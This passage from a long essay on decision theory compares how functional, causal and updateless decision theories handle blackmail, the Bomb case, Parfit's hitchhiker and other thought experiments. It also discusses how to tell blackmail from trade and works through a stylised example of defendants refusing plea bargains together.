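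Under CDT and EDT, the agent pays $100 to take the right box, while under FDT it takes the left. An agent whose policy is to take the right box loses $100 almost every time, while one whose policy is to take the left loses nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake. Even if burning to death is as bad as losing $10 billion, the second policy costs a hundred-trillionth of a dollar on average. The $100 corresponds to the demand in mechanical blackmail, the bomb to the harm, and the note to the letter. In both cases, the danger appears only for agents whom the predictor expects to pay.

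MacAskill thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes any plausible decision theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. He anticipates the objection that nobody should be completely certain of a matter of fact, and replies that people are certain of whatever counts as their evidence. He adds that a similar principle for near certainty would support the same criticism.

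MacAskill's case needs more detail before FDT gives the answer he attributes to it. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment on the essay that it doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, its choice doesn't show how the agent responds to one. An agent who finds a bomb should then take the right box, and UDT also recommends this. Commenters on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a post defending FDT, found a similar gap concerning the note. An agent could resolve to do the opposite of whatever the note predicts, and a predictor who always left a truthful note could not then be as accurate as MacAskill supposes. FDT recommends the left box only if the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to this note. That condition is easy to add to the description, and MacAskill's objection still stands once it is added.

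### Judging by the odds beforehand

Demski, replying to MacAskill, objects to judging FDT by the one case in a trillion trillion that goes wrong. In Bomb, almost everyone with a policy of taking the left box finds it empty. Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then calls the bet foolish. In another comment, a MIRI employee likens it to calling passengers morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. Demski thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across that whole process.

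Unlike the gambler, who has already lost, and the passengers, who cannot get off, the agent looking at the bomb can still take the other box. Critics object to the agent going through with a loss it could avoid, which is different from accepting a good risk and being unlucky. Demski has to say that an agent cannot accept the risk without also being willing to go through with the loss. An agent that would switch boxes on seeing a bomb never had the policy of taking the left one, and an accurate predictor would have known that.

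MacAskill also doubts that people should judge choices by beliefs they no longer hold. Suppose a woman thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tried both and found she prefers hummus. By her earlier beliefs, avocado is the better choice. Demski answers that she should use the earlier beliefs to rank policies, and that even by those beliefs, "eat whichever I turn out to like" beats "eat avocado whatever happens". Policy selection therefore agrees with common sense in this case, as it does in the case of Dai's urn.

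In 2019 a reader argued to Schwarz that if the blackmailer never makes a mistake, no refuser ever receives a letter, so the situations in which FDT does worse are impossible. The reader added that a target who did receive one could conclude that he was going to pay. Schwarz answered that he meant all his cases to involve fallible predictors, which makes them rare but possible. The reader had also argued that, with a fallible predictor, the situations in which FDT does worse are less likely than those in which it does better. Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but does not think this average is an adequate test of a decision theory.

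### The target who might be a prediction

Other defenders argue that the agent in front of the bomb knows less than it seems to. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* illustrates this with a woman who wakes in one of two identical white rooms, chosen by a fair coin toss, and cannot tell which one she is in. She may take a box that holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a fine of $100 if it landed tails. Taking it is worth $4,950 on average. Asking whether she should take it if the coin landed tails is pointless, because she cannot know that it did. Likewise, the agent cannot tell whether it is real or simulated, since the simulated agent sees a bomb too. If the simulated agent takes the left box, the real agent finds that box empty and saves $100. On this view, an agent that takes the left box does not know that it will burn.

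But the woman wins or loses the money in either room, whereas a simulated agent neither burns nor saves $100. Dai's point that a selfish simulation has nothing at stake applies here too. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes the same point in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, and adds that if we stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, anyone who is conscious knows that he is real. A commenter on MacAskill's essay suggests in reply that any model accurate enough to predict a conscious agent must itself be conscious, though nobody knows whether that is true.

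Schwarz received a version of the argument about blackmail in 2020. He insisted that he is real, and beyond that he could find no argument for thinking the point relevant to rational choice. A commenter on the 2025 post raised a further difficulty. Suppose the predictor works out what the agent would do by studying its brain, without simulating it. FDT still recommends the left box, but the agent no longer has any particular reason to suspect that it is a simulation, so FDT's case for refusing cannot rest on that suspicion. If an agent does suspect that it is a simulation, CDT can also recommend refusing, as Cooper and colleagues' method showed for some blackmail cases, so the suspicion does little to support FDT over CDT.

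### Bargains with a losing side

Defenders of FDT have a stronger argument when they attack Guaranteed Payoffs directly. The MIRI employee who commented on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a bet much like counterfactual mugging. The agent wins $2 if it calls a fair coin correctly and owes $1 if it does not, but a good predictor pays winners only if he expects they would have paid after losing. An agent that would pay gains 50 cents on average. An agent that follows Guaranteed Payoffs would keep its dollar after losing, so it never collects the $2 when it wins.

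Another commenter gives the example of someone who refuses to answer questions about a crime. If she is innocent, saying so is better for her than silence. But if she always spoke up when innocent, her silence on other occasions would show that she was guilty. For silence to protect her when she is guilty, she has to stay silent even when she is innocent.

Several commenters mention Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a man is dying in the desert and a driver will take him to town if she believes he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. He has no money with him and no way to commit himself to paying. Once in town, he is safe whether or not he pays. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, supposes that dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and that the driver judges people correctly 70% of the time. A man who would pay loses $300,700 on average, and a man who would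 not loses $700,000. Many people who think Schwarz's target should hand over his dollar also think the hitchhiker should pay, although Guaranteed Payoffs implies that he should keep his money.

The two cases may feel different because of when the sacrifice comes. The hitchhiker pays after things have turned out well, and he can see that his willingness to pay saved his life. The blackmail victim refuses only after his policy has failed to deter the threat. Gratitude and honesty may also favour paying the driver, and a follower of CDT can value both.

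Bentham's Bulldog offers a more gruesome case with the same structure as the hitchhiker's. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those he thinks will cut off one of their legs thirty years later. FDT recommends cutting off the leg if being awake is worth slightly more than a leg. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would be crazy, because by then the person has already been awake for thirty years.

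Critics can accept that the bargains are profitable by distinguishing what someone should do from what sort of person it is good to be. MacAskill proposes using CDT to judge acts, characters and rules alike by their expected results. It may then be best to be someone who refuses blackmail, even though paying is still the right act once the threat has arrived. He sees no paradox in this, since the irrational act and the rational disposition are different things. Parfit takes a similar view of the man who takes the drug.

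Demski replies that MacAskill's proposal leads back to FDT. If we can judge anything by its expected results, we can judge an algorithm's output for a particular input. In Bomb, the best output is "left", even by CDT's standard, because changing the algorithm would also change what the predictor's simulation did. Demski thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, which should contain the best acts. MacAskill sees no reason why these should coincide.

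### What counts as doing well

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly because they think its agents get more of what they want. Whether they do depends on what one counts. For example, if 10,000 targets of mechanical blackmail would all refuse to pay and the false alarm rate is 0.0009, nine of them receive a letter.

| | Targets who would pay | Targets who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per target | $1,000 | $900 |
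| Average loss per letter received | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

Schwarz prefers a test similar to the one in the second row. He would ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose, and he thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better by that standard. The first row answers what he considers an engineer's question, which is how to build an agent that does as well as possible over its lifetime. He accepts that this question is worth asking but thinks the answer depends on the agent's environment. For example, the engineer should not build an FDT agent if someone is going to punish such agents. He cannot prove that his own test is better.

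The commenter who defended FDT on the $1 case compares thought experiments to unit tests, the small checks that programmers run on their code. The commenter counts a theory as passing if the strategy it recommends gets the highest score, and claims that only FDT passes every test. Schwarz answers that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and in his view FDT fails every test in his post.

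MacAskill finds several measures of success in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, including the average result if someone faces the same dilemma repeatedly and the result in worlds that the agent is not in. He thinks they are most often asking which procedure an agent should use to make decisions, which he distinguishes from asking what makes a decision right. In chess, the winner is whoever delivers checkmate, but a player does better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are accounts of what makes a decision right, so he finds it odd to treat FDT as their rival.

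Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers declare one theory better than another without defining what it means to perform well. He proposes an explicit measure, the average result if an official could get a whole population to adopt a given theory, for example through education. If people have correct beliefs and a theory affects their results only through the acts it recommends, CDT beats EDT. Newcomb's problem can break the second assumption, because the predictor may pick up signs of the theory itself, perhaps in someone's body language. Let Δ be how much likelier she is to predict that someone will take both boxes if that person follows CDT instead of EDT. CDT then does better only if

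```
Δ  <  (small prize) / (large prize)
```

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT does better when the difference exceeds a tenth of a percentage point. Applied to blackmail, his measure gives the condition for refusing, because it averages over the whole population, including people who never receive a letter. Schwarz could accept every figure and say that the measure answers the engineer's question.

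### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no decision theory does best in every problem. A predictor could, for example, reward people who always choose the act that comes first in the alphabet. They claim only that FDT appears to do better in "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma. A blackmailer who targeted people because they follow CDT would be treating them unfairly. The blackmailer in mechanical blackmail cares only whether her target will pay, so that problem is fair by this standard.

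Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal definition of fairness, and they give an example that shows the difficulty. Someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while agents that follow other theories may win. This seems unfair, even though the outcome depends only on how people act. The proper comparison would make a CDT agent play the same game against a copy of itself, but they know of no general way to convert one game into the other.

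Schwarz objects to the word "depends". If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A follower of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, and a blackmail victim can say the same about the letter. Schwarz accepts that FDT agents do better in many fair problems in one sense of the word, but he thinks that sense is tailored to FDT and so gives nobody else a reason to adopt the theory.

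Demski gives a partial answer using single-player games, where payoffs depend only on the player's moves and chance, so nobody can reward or punish her for her decision theory. Under UDT, she chooses the strategy with the highest expected value at the start of the game. CDT also requires each later move to be the best one from that point on. Demski acknowledges that Yudkowsky and Soares should have supplied a setting like this. The setting gives "doing best" an exact meaning, but critics can reply that CDT's added requirement is part of being rational. Because it has only one player, it also does not cover threateners who choose policies of their own.

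One of Schwarz's readers tests FDT with a case involving small sums. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back and convinces him that she would have paid only $10 if she had predicted that FDT would recommend keeping the $9. She cannot harm him if he refuses. Under FDT, Fred gives her the $9, because keeping $11 is better than having been paid $10. The case looks fair, since Alice responds to a forecast of what FDT recommends, and Fred ends up a dollar better off. The reader suspects that taking one box in Newcomb's problem sounds right mainly because it reminds people of stories in which greed makes someone lose a great gift.

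### A child who would make life miserable

Schwarz also thinks that in some cases FDT agents do worse by any sensible measure. In Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He is sure that a child would make his life miserable, though he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having the child, his father would probably not have had him, so FDT recommends having it. A follower of CDT has no child and lives happily.

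Defenders say the story undermines itself. If the father faced the same choice, his own father must have faced it too, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason to have children. A commenter in 2022 argued that the father, as described, would have chosen not to have a child, so the two decisions cannot be linked. Schwarz replied that the man only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, and that this is enough for CDT and EDT to give an answer without paradox. He said he would accept correction from a proper application of FDT, but had seen only "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement". A proper application would need the missing account of what else changes when a procedure gives a different output.

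Even if the case works as Schwarz intends, what to count is again in dispute. Among people who exist, those who follow FDT are more miserable. FDT can look better only if we also count people whose fathers would not have had them, and treat never existing as a loss to them. This is much harder to accept than counting the targets who never receive a letter, since those targets exist and benefit from being left alone. The Procreation case is therefore a better argument against FDT as a general theory than against refusing blackmail.

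### Letting the theories compete

Topper hoped to use a simulation to settle whether it makes sense to make a bad situation less likely when one is already in it. He proposes a population of about 10,000 agents, in which random pairs play a game for about 100 rounds. Roughly 1% of the agents then reproduce, with high scorers most likely to do so, and roughly 1% die, with low scorers most likely to die. A few others change type at random. He argues that if agents willing to make the apparently pointless sacrifice spread, that directly demonstrates their advantage.

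The first of his three games is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player scores 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, that player scores 10 and the other 1. A third of the agents always defect, as followers of CDT would; a third always cooperate; and a third follow FDT. Before choosing, each receives a signal about the other's type that is right 90% of the time. An FDT agent whose signal indicates another FDT agent averages about 6.2 if FDT recommends cooperating on that signal and 4.3 if it recommends defecting. It therefore cooperates on that signal and defects on the other two.

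Topper reports that FDT performed well. The game contains no threats, so the result supports refusing blackmail only by analogy, and FDT's advantage depends on agents being able to read each other. He thinks people can do this to some extent, since poker players gain something by watching faces. But selection depends on an agent's total score over all its encounters. Schwarz already accepts that FDT agents often do well by that measure, and their overall success does not help a victim who is ruined by refusing.

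### Refusing as loyalty to an earlier self

A 2026 proposal would resolve the dispute by treating the two sides as studying different subjects. Decision theory would remain the study of which choices are rational. The work of FDT's supporters would become a theory of commitment, the study of how people should bind their later selves to act irrationally. Its central principle is a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to.

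On this proposal, Schwarz and MacAskill are right that refusing with the letter in hand is not the rational choice, and that the target cannot change the past. But FDT's supporters are right that he should still have committed to refusing, and that if he did, he will refuse, out of something like loyalty to his earlier self. The proposal's author applies this to Bomb, imagining an agent who reaches for the right box in terror and cannot bring himself to take it. Whether real people could keep such a commitment at those stakes is an empirical question. The author also doubts that the proposal can ultimately avoid the awkward questions about other possible worlds, and prefers FDT's own formulation.

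Yudkowsky and Soares would have to give up a claim that matters to them, that an FDT agent needs no commitment because it always acts as it would have committed to act. The difference between having committed and acting as if one had matters for a person who never committed. In a discussion of the Bomb thought experiment under MacAskill's essay, a commenter said that even a selfish person would want to commit to taking the left box before opening his eyes. Dai agreed, but imagined the person replying that he had not in fact committed, and that, given what he wanted, taking the right box was rational. Dai was not sure how to answer him.

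Donald had also made no commitment when Stormy's threat arrived. Under FDT, refusing can still be rational for him. If he first hears of the general commitment that afternoon, he has good reason to make it for every future blackmailer who might foresee his response, but to exclude Stormy.

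## Which demands count as blackmail

Donald has to know who counts as a blackmailer before he can commit to refusing future ones. An agent that follows FDT or UDT correctly doesn't need to classify people this way, because it compares how well it expects to do under each policy. Someone who follows the simpler rule "refuse all blackmail" has to separate blackmail from other demands. If they mistake a grocer's price for blackmail, they can't buy food.

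In everyday English, blackmail usually means a threat to reveal a secret, and extortion covers threats more generally. Writers on FDT and UDT mostly use "blackmail" for both, though some of their readers object.

### The missing default

Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010) compares blackmail and trade with people's sense of the default, meaning what happens if nobody does anything special. A blackmailer's decision leaves the victim with two options that are both worse for her than the default, one of which benefits the blackmailer. In trade, the deal is better for a person than the default.

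The default is what would have happened if the person making a demand had never turned up, so it can no longer happen once the demand is made. Suppose a woman must choose between paying $10,000 to have a car and keeping the money but having no car. She may be talking to a car dealer, or to a man who has put a bomb in the car she already owns. Her options are the same in both cases, and only the default differs. Nesov remarks that without a default, refraining from harm looks just like doing good, so the bomber could call her undamaged car a gift. A crude refuser, who resists anyone who could treat her better but doesn't, makes the opposite mistake. She resists even the dealer, because he could have given her the car for free.

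One of Nesov's readers proposed changing the woman's act, holding everything else constant, and seeing what she gives up. Nesov replied that everything else may not stay constant. The bomber's act depends on what she would do, and her act depends on him, so there is no fixed baseline for calling one act a harm and another a benefit. Asking what the bomber would have done otherwise also raises the unsolved problem of how to suppose that a decision procedure had a different output.

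Nesov suspected that blackmail may be what a person's intuition to refuse feels like from the inside, rather than a simple property of a situation. If so, the advice to refuse blackmail depends on an intuition that nobody has explained. He later offered a more exact guess, that people are facing blackmail when they would accept a loss to make their present situation less likely to arise. A reader objected that this also describes the bomber, who commits to a ruinous explosion to make defiance less likely. Nesov answered that the bomber can also choose not to threaten anyone, while his victim can influence only how likely the threat is.

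Another reader looked at what each response encourages. A woman known to buy cars attracts dealers, which suits her, but if she is known to pay bombers, she attracts bombers. *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly notes that successful bargaining does not encourage others to harm anyone. This reasoning is close to the calculation behind the refusal condition. An FDT agent still has to predict what the other person would do if he expected a refusal, but it can be unsure of that prediction and does not have to settle on a definition of blackmail.

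Philosophers have had a similar dispute about coercion. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most of them since Nozick's influential 1969 essay have measured threats against a baseline. Some define the baseline by what people ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* reports that one of them, Wertheimer, considered several baselines useful, depending on what is at issue.

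A case in Nesov's discussion shows why morality seems relevant. A bystander will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if someone pays him $1,000. This looks like extortion, even though the child would drown without him. One reader explained this by saying that people ought to rescue children. Another asked what the bystander would do if he thought nobody responded to incentives. By that test, an ordinary person's demand is blackmail because he would save the child anyway, while the same demand from a being that cared only about paperclips is an offer of trade because it would let the child drown.

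### Would they do it anyway?

In the discussion of Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a reader warned that people who ignore everything that sounds like a threat will end up ignoring their mortgage lender. The reader proposed that a warning is a threat only if carrying it out would leave the person making it worse off than if they had never made it. Otherwise, it is a promise to do what already suits them. The person who replied agreed, provided that nobody had made themselves want the harm in order to get paid, as some stubborn threateners do.

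The target of a demand can ask whether the other side would still carry out the threatened act if nobody ever gave in, and whether it would lose anything by doing so. The first question has to cover every target, because a threatener may punish one who refuses in order to frighten others.

Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* makes the question about cost part of a formal definition. A demand is extortion if it meets these conditions:

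- The threatener does best if the target gives in.
- Giving in leaves the target worse off than the default.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than backing down, and worse off than the default.
- Carrying it out also leaves the target worse off than the default.

Alice's threat to destroy Bob's money meets all four conditions. A buyer's threat to walk away from a sale does not meet the last one, because the seller would be in the same position as before. Armstrong points out that trade negotiations consist largely of threats like the buyer's.

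The two questions give these results for four familiar demands.

| Demand | Would they do it if nobody ever gave in? | Would it cost them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lender will repossess a house unless the borrower pays | Yes, to recover the loan | Not if the house is worth more than the cost of seizing it | Not blackmail |
| A tax authority will prosecute people who do not pay | Probably not | Yes | Blackmail, though few would call it that |
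| Workers will strike unless their pay rises | No | Yes, in wages | Blackmail, though few would call it that |
| A blackmailer will publish a secret unless the target pays | No, unless she gains by publishing | Usually | Usually blackmail |

Suppose the borrower owes $200,000 and her house would fetch $180,000 after all costs. The lender gains $180,000 by repossessing it, so refusing to pay would not deter lenders, and she should pay if she can. Samin says the same of rent, which a landlord can collect from another tenant after an eviction. If seizing the house costs more than it is worth, the lender repossesses it only to keep other borrowers paying, so the warning counts as a threat. But a borrower known to ignore such warnings would never have received the loan, so she is in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker and should pay under FDT. The test gives the wrong answer here because the lender's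 ability to threaten her made the loan possible.

Taxes are harder to classify. Imprisoning people costs the state money, and it would have much less reason to imprison tax evaders if prison never induced anyone to pay. One of Nesov's readers worried that by this reasoning people should defy the law in general. The reader had settled on never submitting to blackmail except from certain organisations, but found this rule ugly. In the discussion of Samin's post, one participant called taxation a mixture of a trade, a threat and a solution to a collective problem. The reply was that taxes are somewhat like threats but not clearly unfair, since people want everyone to pay for a government that works. Under the refusal condition, a taxpayer should pay whether or not taxes count as blackmail, because his refusal would not make the government any less likely to tax him.

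In a strike, the test can classify both sides' demands as blackmail, because workers lose wages by striking and the employer loses output by holding out. When firefighters strike, city hall and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public. If both refuse all blackmail, the strike never ends. Armstrong describes a dispute over a pay cut in which the union treats the company's long-standing pay as the default, while managers treat a profitable company as the default, which in a declining industry means lower pay. Workers who would leave for better jobs anyway are a clearer case, because their warning is true whatever the employer does.

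Stormy's threat is the easiest to classify as blackmail, because she would lose by publishing Donald's secret. But if a newspaper would pay her $50,000 for the story, she would publish it even if nobody ever paid for silence. A policy of refusing to pay would then not protect Donald, and he would be bargaining with someone who has another buyer.

Armstrong gives three versions of a case in which a photographer sells pictures of an adulterous couple back to them. In the first, the couple wander into a picture of someone else, so he could claim to be doing them a favour by suppressing it. In the second, he waits where lovers tend to meet in order to photograph them. In the third, he waits there without that plan, but photographers who work elsewhere cannot make a living and leave the trade. His intentions don't clearly settle whether the third version is blackmail. It is clearer if we ask what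 would happen if nobody ever paid, because photographers would then have no financial reason to be there.

The target often has to guess the answers, and the other side has a reason to mislead him. One of Nesov's readers imagines a racketeer who claims that someone else is planning an attack and that he can prevent it for a fee. Armstrong's diplomatic equivalent is a negotiator who regrets that he may not be able to control his army or his president.

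Sometimes both sides know the facts and still disagree about the default. Armstrong writes that in the Cuban missile crisis, the American default was no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviet default was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans did in Turkey. Once Soviet ships were sailing towards the blockade, the default seemed to be nuclear war, and hardly any demand would count as extortion compared with that.

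### Threats made against a group

Even when a demand is plainly blackmail, being the only target to refuse can be a mistake. Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with twenty targets. If one resists, the extortionist carries out the threat against that one and the other nineteen pay. The extortionist may even hope for a refusal, because a single punishment makes the threat credible to everyone else. The incentives change when many terrorists threaten one government, because there is no other target to impress and the government has a strong reason to resist to avoid encouraging more terrorists.

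Armstrong's *Blackmail, continued* (2014) applies this to American prosecutors, who are often said to pile up charges so that defendants will accept a plea bargain, pleading guilty in return for a lighter sentence. To keep the threat credible, prosecutors occasionally need someone to refuse and receive a huge sentence. A defendant who announces that he will never accept a deal may therefore be volunteering to be the example. *Plea Bargaining's Uncertainty Problem* describes defendants who went to trial, received long sentences and now serve as cautionary tales.

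Plea bargaining looks vulnerable to defendants jointly refusing to plead guilty. Harvard Kennedy School reports that more than 90% of state and federal convictions come from guilty pleas. *No Justice, No Pleas* (Crespo 2022) quotes a head prosecutor whose office files about 7,000 felony cases a year and can hold only 400 to 500 trials.

Suppose a prosecutor's office has 7,000 defendants and can try 500 of them. Each can plead guilty and serve two years, or refuse and risk a trial. For simplicity, every trial ends in a conviction and a ten-year sentence. The office chooses at random whom to try among those who refuse, and drops the cases it cannot try. With these invented sentences, the results are as follows.

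| Defendants who refuse | Chance that a refuser goes to trial | Average sentence for refusing | Sentence for pleading guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 years | 2 years |
| 500 | 100% | 10 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 50% | 5 years | 2 years |
| 2,500 | 20% | 2 years | 2 years |
| 5,000 | 10% | 1 year | 2 years |
| 7,000 | 7% | 0.7 years | 2 years |

A defendant who refuses alone gets eight extra years and changes nothing for anyone else. Refusing becomes the better choice only when more than 2,500 defendants do it. If all 7,000 refuse, they serve 5,000 years in total, compared with 14,000 if they all plead guilty, but 500 of them serve all of that time, at ten years each.

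Prosecutors need not choose defendants for trial at random, however. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2010), in *The Prisoners’ (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, argue that a known order of priority can break up a joint refusal. Defendants facing the most serious charges know they would be tried, so they plead guilty, which frees the office to threaten the next group. In the example, all 14 groups of 500 plead guilty in turn and the office never holds a trial. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar compare the defendants to a battalion of unarmed soldiers who could together overwhelm an opponent with one bullet, but he threatens to shoot whoever attacks first.

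Suppose all 7,000 defendants follow UDT and each knows that the others do. Each chooses a policy as if he did not yet know his place on the list, and refusing to plead guilty means an average of 0.7 years in prison, compared with two for pleading guilty. He therefore refuses even if he is among the first 500, where refusing means ten years. Defendants who update on their place on the list plead guilty.

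Armstrong agrees that a population of UDT agents would refuse together and never face the threat, but few defendants are UDT agents. If only 70 of the 7,000 are, the office can try every one of them, so under UDT they should plead guilty too. Some readers thought the 70 could escape by proving to prosecutors that they would never give in. Others replied that prosecutors would also have to convince everyone else that they could tell the difference, or letting the 70 go would encourage more refusals. One reader doubted that prosecutors look for such signals and suggested that they follow a fixed script of stacking charges and seeking the full sentence if the defendant refuses.

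Joint refusal has occasionally worked. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar repeat a New York public defender's story about prosecutors who decided that forgery was worse than robbery, then relented when forgery defendants refused to plead guilty to felonies. They consider a lasting strike very unlikely, partly because defence lawyers owe loyalty to each client and cannot sacrifice one for the others. Crespo thinks they are too pessimistic because they leave out community organisers, who can build enough solidarity for people to risk retaliation. He points to recent plea strikes that succeeded.

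Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar also expect that the state would respond to fewer guilty pleas by giving prosecutors more money or making trials cheaper. In the example, defendants no longer do better on average by refusing together once the office can try 1,400 of them, nearly three times as many as before. Crespo doubts that local governments would pay for an increase that large.
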